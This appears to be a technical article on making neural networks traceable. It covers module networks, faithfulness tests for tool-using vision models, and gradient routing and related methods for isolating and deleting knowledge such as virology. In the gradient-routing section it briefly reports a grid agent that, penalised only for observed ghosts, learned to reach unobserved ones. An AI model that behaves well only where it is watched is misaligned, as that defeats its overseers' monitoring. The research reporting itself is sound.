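Adding up the probabilities removes this bypass but counts badly. Two overlapping boxes around the same dog count as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each count as one. The `count` module, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes without receiving any image features. It recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points of accuracy lost through simple adding.

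#### Words that carry their neighbours with them

The phrase "red car" becomes `filter[red](find[car])`. But a transformer computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" can also contain "red". `find` may then return only the red cars, and `filter` removes nothing. This leakage between words in the question is similar to a problem in layers of named concepts, which a later section covers.

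The remedy is to blank out the other words before the transformer computes the vector. In one example, the original `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas in the picture was eating. The version without context found them. When Subramanian and colleagues used this method alone, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, probably because context also helps determine what a word means.

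#### A function missing from the list

The text network answers questions such as which touchdown was the longest. The program for that question is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`, where `find` should mark every touchdown in the passage and `find-max-num` should choose the longest. If the designer leaves out `find-max-num`, `find` has to choose the longest touchdown itself, so its label no longer describes what it does.

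Subramanian and colleagues measured faithfulness here on 215 questions for which they had marked the correct passages of text, or spans. A module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and its score is

I = −Σᵢ log(probability given to correct span i),

so lower is better. One correct span with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and with 0.01 it scores 4.6. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the average score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4. It is hard to say how good 6.5 is. Two correct spans have to share the probability, so even a perfect module scores 1.39 on them, and more spans raise that minimum further.

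#### A catch-all module

Some questions don't fit any program, so the designers also tried a module called `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the passage. In a network that learned its programs from the answers alone, this module raised the question-answering score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better).

The `extract-answer` module is opaque, and whenever the parser picks it, the other modules aren't trained on that example. The transformer that all the modules share also learns to do the reasoning internally. A designer who needs a catch-all module should probably train it separately and label all its answers as untraced.

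#### Training modules on their own outputs

The most direct remedy is to train modules on correct outputs. For the photographs, Subramanian and colleagues pre-trained `find` and `filter` on simpler questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which people had already marked the objects. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy.

The text network improved even more when the researchers used simple rules to generate approximate labels for the two modules that find numbers and dates. The average faithfulness score improved from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score on the questions rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without labels improved too. The general `find` module, for example, went from 13.7 to 7.6, perhaps because the modules downstream now had a fixed job and `find` had to produce the input they required. If labels are expensive, a designer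 may get much of the benefit by labelling only a few modules.

### Faithful modules don't always generalise better

If each module performs its assigned step, the network should handle new combinations of steps. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on the photographs in three ways, including training on programs of up to 7 modules and testing on longer ones. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

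With text, the result was the opposite. The researchers trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". It scored 78.3 with labels for module outputs and 32.3 without them. But the labels also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of faithfulness from that of more training data.

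Berlot-Attwell describes a related test called CLOSURE, which recombines familiar CLEVR steps in new ways. A module network that passed large blocks of features between its modules failed even when the testers gave it the correct programs. A successor that passed only vectors did almost perfectly on all but one type of question. Passing only vectors may have helped, but the successor also shared weights between its modules and gave every module the image features, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it did.

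The safest reading is that faithfulness is worth its drawbacks if someone will use the trace, but that it does not reliably improve accuracy.

### When a language model writes the program

Researchers still build the older kind of module network. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (2025) uses one module for each stage of chip manufacture, so that engineers can examine the intermediate stages. But much recent work on questions about images uses a general vision-language model that writes code or calls tools such as cropping. This approach has the old problem too. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) warns that a valid program can still feed irrelevant evidence through plausible-looking steps.

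In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two models that crop a photograph before answering a question about a small object in it. A third model judged whether at least one of the crops contained the object, which is a lenient test. Only 57 per cent of one model's correct answers and 43 per cent of the other's had such a crop.

Hou and colleagues suspect that the training reward caused the problem, because it depended on the final answer and on whether the model had used a tool, but not on what the tool returned. They trained their own model with an added reward for useful crops, and report much more faithful cropping with no loss of accuracy. The added reward is another form of supervision on module outputs. However, a crop of the right object doesn't prove that the answer came from the crop, since the model still has the full photograph. Accuracy doesn't show this either, because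 *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found no consistent relation between faithfulness and accuracy in models of this type.

Changing the intermediate output is a better test. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) let four models draw on an image while working on a problem, for example to highlight an object or add a line. In a second run, the researchers returned corrupted drawings. If a model relied on its drawings, its accuracy should have dropped.

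Accuracy changed by about 14 percentage points on average in 3D scenes. On 2D problems such as geometry and puzzles, the average barely changed, from 43.0 to 42.9 per cent, although accuracy rose on some types of problem and fell on others. An engineer who assumed that the model used the drawings to reach its answers on 2D problems would often be wrong. GPT-5.5 also scored higher with no drawings (50.2 per cent overall) than with correct ones (44.6 per cent), so a model can depend on an intermediate step that makes it less accurate.

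*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) prevents the bypass more strictly. A model writes down everything relevant in the picture as a readable list, called the state. In a box-pushing puzzle, the state gives the positions of the walls, player, box and goal. The model also writes a program that searches for a solution. The program receives the state but not the picture, so a misread wall is an error in the state and an illegal move is an error in the program.

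To check that the programs used the state and did not have the answers written into them, the researchers took 400 questions the programs had answered correctly, 200 from each of two puzzle sets. Without changing the programs, they edited the state so that the correct answer changed. The programs gave the new correct answer in 98.0 per cent of cases on one set and 93.5 per cent on the other.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking trace, but it covers only the programs. The state can still be wrong, and the model that submits the final answer has the picture and may answer without running a program. Requiring an explicit state raised accuracy by 0.8 to 6.0 points on four benchmarks, compared with a version that had the same tools but no required state, though it used 1.7 to 2.8 times as much output text.

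### Modules that can't drift from their labels

A designer who knows exactly how to perform a step doesn't have to train a module for it. Mascharka and colleagues wrote their "and" and "or" modules by hand. In each region, "and" takes the smaller of two mask values and "or" takes the larger. Berlot-Attwell describes a system that fixes most of its operations and learns mainly to recognise properties such as colour and shape. He credits it with perfect traceability. That seems fair for the fixed operations, but a learned shape recogniser could still rely on familiar colours to identify cubes.

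In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) calculates the weights of every module from a known algorithm and trains none of them. The modules read from and write to an external memory in which each cell holds one number with a known meaning. At each step, a controller, itself a small network with calculated weights, switches on one module and chooses which cells to read and write. All the modules receive the same numbers, but those that are switched off output zero.

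To find the smallest number in a list, the system needs three modules: one to start, one to update and one to stop. Given 7, 3 and 5, it runs like this:

1. The start module copies 7 into the cell for the current minimum and moves to the second number.
2. The update module compares 7 with 3, using min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2. This gives (10 − 4) / 2 = 3, which replaces the 7.
3. The update module compares 3 with 5 and gets (8 − 2) / 2 = 3, so the minimum stays the same.
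4. The list has ended, so the stop module marks the run as complete and passes on 3.

An engineer can read the memory after each step and see exactly what the network has done. The modules are faithful to their assigned functions because their weights can't compute anything else.

Building networks this way limits their generality. Leon also builds a sorting network and one that finds the shortest route through a graph with A*, a standard search algorithm. The minimum and sorting networks work on lists of different lengths, but the route-finder's weights work for only one graph, which has seven points. A larger restriction is that someone must already know the algorithm. That is easy for `count` and `equal`, so a designer has little reason to let training decide what they do. But nobody can write out the weights for `find[dogs]` this way, so that module still has to learn from examples, and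 someone has to check what it learned.

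## Assigning a region by controlling which data can update it

A designer who can't write out a module's weights can still decide which examples may change them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method for this in *Gradient Routing*. To keep what a language model learns about viruses in one place, the designer reserves a region, such as a group of neurons in an ordinary layer. When the model trains on the word "virus", the error adjusts that region but not the neighbouring neurons. The method needs no parser or list of reasoning steps, so it suits broad functions that nobody can write as a program, such as knowing about viruses.

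### How the mask works

Training works backwards from the error to the weights. To find out how a neuron's output affected the error, the training program adds up its effects through every later neuron that reads it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a mask value that the designer chooses:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v).

L is the error on one example, v is the neuron's output, u runs over the neurons that read v directly, and α is the mask value for the connection from v to u. The tildes mark gradients that the masks have altered. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no learning signal passes back along that connection. For example, if a neuron affects the error by 0.3 through one later neuron and by 0.2 through another, ordinary training uses the sum, 0.5, but setting α to 0 on the 0.2 connection leaves 0.3. The designer can choose different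 masks for different examples, or for different words in one sentence.

In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask only the outputs of a few layers, which takes one line of code per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same value but blocks the gradient. If the activation is 4 and the mask is 0.25, the line gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 4. The result would be 4 with any mask, but a mask of 0.25 reduces the gradient to a quarter of its usual size.

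The forward pass, the computation from input to answer, therefore stays the same. Every part of the network still contributes to the answer for every example, including parts that the example can't update.

### Splitting a code, and checking what each half lacks

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Cloud and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits with a code of 32 numbers. To make the top 16 numbers encode digits 0 to 4 and the bottom 16 encode digits 5 to 9, they let the reconstruction error for each image train the encoder only through the half assigned to that image's digit. One decoder read all 32 numbers and learned to rebuild every digit.

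Splitting the training in this way doesn't guarantee that the content splits too. The bottom half might learn to encode curves and strokes from the digits 5 to 9, and a 3 also consists of curves and strokes. To check for this, the researchers trained an additional decoder on each half alone, which they called a certificate. Each certificate tried to rebuild all ten digits from its 16 numbers, without affecting the encoder. These are the average errors per pixel for the bottom half:

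| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only on digits 5–9, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties, the bottom half held information about the digits 5 to 9 and almost none about the others. The last row shows that restricting an encoder's training data may not be enough to make it a specialist. That encoder was never trained on the digits 0 to 4, but its code still contained enough information to rebuild them.

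The main penalty discourages large numbers in the code, which pushes the bottom half towards zero on every image. For a 7, the reconstruction error counteracts the penalty, because the decoder can't reconstruct the image well without those numbers. For a 3, routing prevents the reconstruction error from doing this, so the bottom half falls close to zero. Without penalties, the bottom half did not specialize in one group of digits. It was useless for both groups, or useful for both if each group had its own main decoder.

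A failed decoder, like a failed probe, is usually weak evidence that information is missing. Here, the certificate produced nearly the same image every time for digits 0 to 4. This check is stronger than most because the certificate rebuilt digits 5 to 9 from the same 16 numbers, so it wasn't simply incapable of decoding images.

The researchers also split the code into ten parts, one per digit. But they call separating the digits "unnatural" and say it needs a specific setup and heavy penalties. When they used the same method to divide 100 classes of photographs between two halves of an image classifier, the halves specialised strongly but accuracy fell significantly. They attribute the fall to the routing, not the penalty.

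### One number for California

Individual entries in a transformer's residual stream normally have no readable meaning. Cloud and colleagues tried to reserve one entry for one concept. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters, and whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only the first entry of the stream in layers 6 to 18.

They then looked for the words whose output vectors aligned most closely with that entry. "California" came first, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the researchers had not routed. Changing that one number by 30 during text generation steered the model towards the subject. Four of the five steered samples in the paper mention California, although one of those places the California wine industry in Florida, and the fifth is about the nervous system.

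The entry is clearly related to California, but the label is too narrow. The 300 closest words include "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger", but also many foreign countries and cities, and a few words with no obvious connection to California, such as "timeout" and "villain". An engineer who took a large value there to mean that the model was about to mention California could easily be wrong.

### Deleting a region to see what it held

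If a region holds all of a network's knowledge about a subject, deleting it should remove that knowledge and nothing else. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a model of 28 million parameters that wrote children's stories. A fifth of its training stories mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, and the aim was to make a model that couldn't handle such stories. The method has three steps:

1. Add 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.
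2. Train the whole model from scratch. On words that are typical of tree stories, weaken or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers.
3. Delete the added neurons, then retrain very briefly on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage.

The masks depend on how typical a word is. The original neurons learn normally from "the", at about 0.27 times the usual strength from "bird", and at −0.75 times from "tree". A negative value means training makes those neurons worse at predicting the word.

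The researchers then withheld some of the labels and treated the unlabelled tree stories as ordinary ones. In this test, deleting the region removed more of the ability than data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains a new model on the rest. When every tree story had a label, filtering was the most robust method, as expected, because the filtered model had never seen a tree story. In a control model trained without routing, deleting the added neurons had a negligible effect.

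Routing made the model worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. After the deletion, one story left out a word, presumably "tree": "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

With reversed updates, the original neurons might learn to suppress "tree" while the region learns to overcome the suppression. Deleting the region could then leave a model that still understands trees but avoids the word. Cloud and colleagues call this a possible tug of war. Their preliminary measurements suggest that it isn't the main effect, because the model also did worse than a filtered model on the other words in tree stories.

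#### The larger model

The test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters is more revealing about how cleanly the method assigns a function. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 words or pieces of words related to virology, including "virus", "vaccine" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The training data was mostly general web text, with some biology papers relevant to weapons. After training, they did the following:

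1. They deleted the 80 neurons in each layer.
2. They retrained the model on general text for 32 steps, or about 4 million tokens.
3. They retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers, to see how easily the knowledge came back.

| Text used for the test | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Biology papers, ignoring the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
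| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the region hurt the model's performance on general text slightly more than on biology. The rest of the model relied on the region for ordinary language, so the label "virology" would have been wrong for most of what it did. This happened because the masks used in training kept the 20 words from updating the other neurons in those layers but didn't keep other text from updating the region.

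After retraining, less than 2 per cent of the damage to general text remained, compared with about 11 per cent of the damage to biology, even though the model had just trained on two biology papers. So the remaining neurons could quickly take over the region's work on general text, but less of its work on biology. The damage to biology was almost as large on words that the researchers had not routed, so the model had lost more than the routed terms.

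This is reasonable evidence that the method can remove knowledge, but a removable region doesn't necessarily handle only its assigned function. The result before retraining is the relevant one for traceability, because an engineer traces outputs in the intact model. In that model, activity in the region could reflect virology or almost anything else.

Routing each word without looking at its neighbours may have added to the problem. Cloud and colleagues did this, so "cell" went to the virology region even in a sentence about prisons. They say other applications may need routing that depends on the whole text.

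### Two experts in a grid

Gradient routing can also assign whole experts. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted it to reach the diamond and not the ghost, but only some episodes gave the training program a record of which one the agent had reached. The agent's input showed which squares were under observation.

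The network had one expert for diamonds, one for ghosts and a router to mix their outputs. The agent earned a reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost. When an observed episode ended at the diamond, only the diamond expert learned from the reward, and the router learned to pick that expert. Observed episodes that ended at the ghost trained the ghost expert in the same way. Unobserved episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert.

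With only 1 per cent of squares observed, the remaining agent scored well above zero, where each diamond counted as +1 and each ghost as −1. At 5 per cent, it did about as well as agents that had ordinary rewards and six times as many observed squares. An agent that lost reward only for observed ghosts learned to avoid those but walk to unobserved ones when they were closer.

Specialisation depended on both the router and the masks. When the researchers fixed the router to mix the experts equally, the experts specialised early in training but tended to lose their specialisation later. When they kept the router but removed the masks, the experts didn't specialise reliably, which was also true of the ordinary mixtures of experts described earlier.

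The label "ghost expert" can mislead, because removing that expert doesn't remove the skill of reaching ghosts. Both experts have to see the grid and find a path across it. The agent still walked onto a ghost if it was on the shortest path to the diamond. Cloud and colleagues distinguish between a capability, such as finding a path to a square, and a disposition, the tendency to choose that path. They suspect that dispositions are easier to isolate, because two behaviours often share the same capabilities. But deleting a disposition can leave the remaining module having to handle situations that it never handled in training. That caused little trouble on a grid of 25 squares, but might cause more in a realistic task.

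### Why unlabelled examples end up in the region

Gradient routing would be much less useful if it worked only on labelled examples. In the story model, many tree stories had no label and could update every neuron, but deleting the region still removed much of what the model had learned from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and explain it in three steps:

1. The labelled examples create useful features in the region.
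2. These features also help with related examples that have no label, because the region takes part in every forward pass.
3. The error on those examples is therefore already small, so the rest of the network has little reason to learn the same features.

Suppose the network has to raise the score of the word "tree" by 10 points to predict it well, and the region has already learned from labelled stories to add 8 of them. An unlabelled story can update every neuron, but only 2 points of error remain. If the region had been off, the other neurons would have had to learn to add all 10.

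DEMix, a design by Gururangan and colleagues, does roughly this. It assigns one expert in each layer to each domain of text and runs only the expert for the current domain. Cloud and colleagues built a version with one expert for labelled tree stories and one for everything else. When every tree story had a label, deleting the tree expert made the model worse at tree stories, as intended. When some labels were missing, deleting it made the model better at them, because the general expert had trained on all the ordinary stories and the unlabelled tree stories, and generated better stories than the tree expert did.

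*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why DEMix struggles when one domain has much less text than another. DEMix's experts share no core, so each has to learn basic language from its own data.

DEMix is easier to trace than gradient routing because only one expert per layer processes a piece of text, so an engineer knows which expert ran, even if a second expert has learned the same things. With gradient routing, the whole network runs on every input, and the engineer has to work out how much the assigned region contributed.

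Absorption can also make a region's label too narrow. The effect that captures unlabelled tree stories probably also put Oregon and Texas into the entry for California. The designer chooses which examples must go to the region, but how much related material it also covers depends on training.

### Selective gradient masking

The results for the 0.7-billion-parameter model point to two weaknesses: other text can use the region, and routed text can still change some weights outside it. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published a variant called selective gradient masking that addresses both. The designer reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) in every layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

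| Text | Forward pass | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network on | Only the region |
| Labelled as something else | Region set to zero | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | Whole network on | All |

Setting the region to zero forces the rest of the network to manage without it. That is the practice the larger model lacked.

The methods also differ in where they apply the mask. The original method blocks the gradient at a neuron's activation, which protects the neuron's incoming weights but still lets the weights that carry its activation to later layers change. It also stops earlier layers from receiving any gradient through that activation. Selective gradient masking computes all gradients normally and then discards the updates to weights outside the region, so it protects more weights and disturbs the remaining updates less.

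#### Wrong labels

Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The largest model had 64 million parameters, and its region for Spanish consisted of 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. They then hid the labels of some Spanish stories and measured how much of the model's Spanish ability remained after they deleted the region.

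In one run, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 per cent as many. The paper calls this percentage leakage, meaning target knowledge that ends up outside the region, not unlabelled information that passes through an interface. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. Data filtering has 100 per cent leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

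Larger models leaked less, which is encouraging, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters. English and Spanish also differ in most of their words, so they are probably easier to separate than virology and the rest of biology.

The same study offers the most direct evidence for absorption. The researchers took a trained model, turned off the masks and measured how strongly each story would change each weight, relative to the weight's size. Spanish stories would mainly change weights in the region, and English stories would mainly change the rest. Shilov and colleagues conclude that absorption occurs. However, both languages produced updates of similar size in the weights outside the region, and the model had trained with perfect labels. The measurement shows where updates from Spanish stories would go once the region already handles Spanish, but not how the division forms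 when labels are missing. A paper by Roland and colleagues, which shares two authors with this study, still lists the absorption explanation as something to investigate directly.

#### Relearning, and the cost

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to isolate biology. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, so some biology inevitably remained in articles on other subjects. After deleting the region, they retrained the model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until it matched an ordinary model:

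| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, a method that corrupts knowledge after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |

Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology. The slow relearning suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone and not just hidden. But selective gradient masking also made the model slightly worse on general subjects, which may explain part of the delay. An ordinary model would have reached the same general performance with about 5 or 6 per cent less computation (the paper gives both figures). To match its performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment, an ordinary model would have needed 38 per cent less computation, compared with 67 per cent less for the stricter filter and 7 per cent less for the looser one.

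The original version of gradient routing did much worse on this test. Its final model was about as good as a model a fifth of the way through training on loosely filtered data. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the researchers gave every variant a region of the same size, and Cloud and colleagues say their method is sensitive to such choices.

A result in the appendix matters more for traceability than any of these. Before the deletion, with the region switched on, the model was still so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85 per cent less computation. So the region kept biology out of the other weights but didn't learn much biology itself. A 64-neuron region may be too small, and the strict masks also stop biology data from improving anything outside it. When the researchers enlarged the region to 256 neurons and let biology data update some of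 the shared weights, the figure fell to 30 per cent, but deleting the region then removed somewhat less of the model's biology knowledge.

A region that is bad at its subject is acceptable if the designer wants to delete that subject, but not if the designer wants to trace answers, because a trace is worth reading only if the model's answers are good.

### One module for each domain

The main follow-up of 2026 aims for modules that work well when they are on. Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core that always runs and one small module per domain. The layer's output is a sum:

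h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, each of the other E terms is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. No router chooses the modules. During training, the label on the text decides which one to turn on, and afterwards the operator decides.

Text about virology always updates the virology module. It sometimes updates the core too (half of the time in the main experiment), which lets the core learn some virology. General text always updates the core. Training occasionally switches on a random module during general text, so that the core works equally well with or without a module.

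The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured performance against an ordinary model's progress during training, so a score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model is as good as the ordinary one was after 60 per cent of its training. On fully labelled text, GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models but required only as much training as one of them.

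With half of the labels missing, the model with a module switched off scored 0.60 on that module's subject, while the filtered models scored 0.85. Lower scores are better because the aim is to remove the subject. A score of 0.60 still leaves a lot of ability, but the core alone can predict much of a virology paper from general patterns in scientific English. Roland and colleagues also report that the extra errors after a deletion fall mainly on a small set of words specific to the subject. This result is much closer to a clean assignment than the result for the 0.7-billion-parameter model, where the deletion damaged everything.

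When every text had a label, training a core first and then adding small adapters, a form of staged training, worked about as well as gradient routing. GRAM was better when labels were missing and when several modules were on at once. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, whereas the adapters interfered with each other.

The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The AI company Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models. The October 2026 paper *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* pursues a related idea in mixtures of experts, aiming to move hazardous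 knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

### What an engineer can read from a region

Suppose a model with a virology module gives a wrong answer about a vaccine. An engineer can switch the module off and ask again. If the answer changes, the module contributed to it. Because each layer adds its parts together, the engineer can also see the exact vector the module added in each layer. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activation in a region could serve as a warning that the model is using a particular capability. This would be of little use in their 0.7-billion-parameter model, because the region was also involved in processing ordinary language, but it seems plausible that it would work in GRAM.

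However, none of these methods specifies what the numbers in the module's vector should stand for. The masks only control which text can change the weights. Unlike `find[dogs]`, the virology module in layer 5 has no correct output to check against. It might have supplied false information about the vaccine, or true information that the core then misused, but the engineer would see several hundred unlabelled numbers in either case.

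Cloud and colleagues mention the idea of giving every neuron its own subject, but they suspect that simple attempts to assign many concepts to separate parts of the network would make it considerably worse at its task.

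## Assigning cognitive domains to experts by staged training

Gradient routing can reserve part of a network for a subject such as virology, while *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) assigns parts to kinds of thinking. Its design, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer of a language model, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router picks one of them for each token, so an engineer can colour each word of an answer by the expert that handled it, which looks like a ready-made trace.

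The four domains come from neuroscience. The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network, and the social expert to the theory-of-mind network, which is active when people think about what others believe or intend. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember things, or follow a long story. The logic expert corresponds to the multiple-demand network, though "logic" is a narrow name for a network that supports attention and working memory and responds to many kinds of difficult task.

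### Four copies of every layer

AlKhamissi and colleagues start from a pretrained model and make four copies of each layer. In each layer, a small router selects one copy for each token based on the token's current vector. Only that copy fully processes the token, so the amount of computation stays close to the original model's, although the layers hold about four times as many weights.

The experts can use information from one another. When the logic expert processes a token, its attention heads can attend to all the earlier tokens, including those that the social expert processed. The expert also receives everything that earlier layers have added to the token's residual stream.

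Each copy includes the attention heads as well as the neurons. When the experts instead shared their attention heads, which is the more common design, the same training made them specialise as intended in a model with 1 billion parameters, but only partly in two smaller models and not at all in models with 1.7 and 3 billion. Copying whole layers worked reliably in the larger models too.

### The three stages

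The first two stages use a small set of 3,055 worked answers. The researchers collected about 1,000 questions each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge from existing datasets. Where a dataset had no written reasoning, OpenAI's o1 model wrote it. GPT-4o then assigned each phrase of the reasoning to one of the four experts, so a single answer can train several experts. The language expert had no dataset of its own and learned from the phrases assigned to it.

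| Stage | Data | What chooses the expert | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,055 labelled answers | GPT-4o's labels | The experts |
| 2 | The same answers | The router, which mixes its top two choices | The routers |
| 3 | 939,000 general instruction examples | The router, which uses its top choice | All |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues recommend this order, with the experts trained first and the router afterwards. All three stages score the model only on predicting the next token, so the router gets no label for the "right" expert in stage 2. But the experts now differ, so if the logic expert gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 and the social expert gives it 0.5, the router lowers the error by shifting towards the logic expert.

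The researchers found that the routing barely changed during stage 3, even though that stage has about 300 times as many examples as the earlier stages and nothing in it enforces the division. This is probably their most useful result for a designer, because it suggests that a few thousand labelled examples can set up a division that survives much longer training. Each expert's internal computation may still have changed, since an expert can keep receiving the same kind of token while learning to do something new with it.

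### What the division costs in accuracy

The first version of the paper, from 2025, tested two models with 1 billion parameters and reported that MiCRo outperformed comparable baselines. The later version adds models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and claims only that MiCRo outperforms or matches them. There are two baselines: a dense model with the same training data, and a model with four copies of each layer but no assigned domains. These are the scores, in per cent, for two models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family:

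| Model | GSM8K (word problems) | Minerva Math | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| 1B, unassigned experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| 1B, MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| 3B, dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| 3B, unassigned experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| 3B, MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

The later version reports four more benchmarks. Across all eight, the dense model beat MiCRo on seven at both sizes. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but the 3.2-point gap on MMLU is too large for that. MiCRo did much better than the unassigned experts on word problems, but at 3 billion parameters the two scored about the same on MMLU and BBH. So splitting the model seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, and assigning domains seems to recover part of the loss.

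Which model scores higher also depends on the version of the results and on further training. In the first version, the 1B MiCRo model averaged slightly higher than the dense one on the four benchmarks in the table, 25.1 to 24.8. In the later version, MiCRo's scores are unchanged, but the dense model leads with an average of 25.4. After a further round of training on preferences between answers, MiCRo led again, 26.8 to 25.4.

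### Removing experts and favouring them

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. GPT-4o sorted the MMLU and BBH tasks into four groups to match the experts, but the match was only partial. For example, performance on BBH's social tasks also fell significantly when the researchers removed the world expert.

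Removing the language expert reduced scores on all the benchmarks, usually to chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the language network processes a sentence before other networks take over. But MiCRo can't do arithmetic without its language expert, whereas people with global aphasia still can, as the first section described. This contrast is a little unfair, since MiCRo has to read every problem as text. Still, the early layers send most tokens to the language expert whatever the subject, so the label "language" understates how much the model depends on it.

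When an expert is missing, its tokens presumably go to the router's next choice. A small drop in score may therefore mean only that another expert can do the job, a kind of compensation that a later section covers. An improvement means that the router had been sending tokens to an expert that handled them badly, so a maths token marked "social" can be a routing mistake. In the first version, removing the expert that the researchers judged least relevant to word problems raised the 1B Llama model's score from 34.7 to 39.0.

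The same switches can also steer the model's answers. The researchers kept only the language expert and one other, and compared the answers from different pairs to the same prompt. Without the social expert, the answers became more analytical and lost their empathy. The evidence is a handful of example answers, so it shows that steering can work but not how often it does. A comparison with simply asking the model for an analytical answer would also be useful.

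### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

The exact position of a brain network varies between people, so neuroscientists find it with a localiser, a short test that compares activity in two conditions. To find the language network, they compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran three such tests on MiCRo. For each test, they took the 1 per cent of units that responded most selectively and counted how many lay in each expert.

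In the first version, the language test picked out units mostly in the language expert, and the multiple-demand test mostly in the logic expert. In the later version, the language units were in the language expert in the early layers but in the world expert in the deeper layers, so even the language expert's label fits only in the early layers.

The theory-of-mind test did not pick out the social expert. The researchers suggest that it had too few examples, with only 10 pairs compared with 240 for language and 100 for multiple demand. This is plausible because, with so few pairs, many units will differ between the conditions by chance. It is easy to check by writing more pairs, or by testing whether two halves of a larger set pick out the same units.

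Another possible explanation is that the social expert is not mainly a theory-of-mind module. Only 328 of the 1,028 examples in its training set came from theory-of-mind datasets, and the rest covered irony, humour, emotions, general social advice and similar topics. The units that track beliefs might then be in another expert, even if "social" is an accurate name for this one. The model did learn something about beliefs, since the 1B Llama version scored 59.2 per cent on a theory-of-mind benchmark, compared with 55.8 for the dense model.

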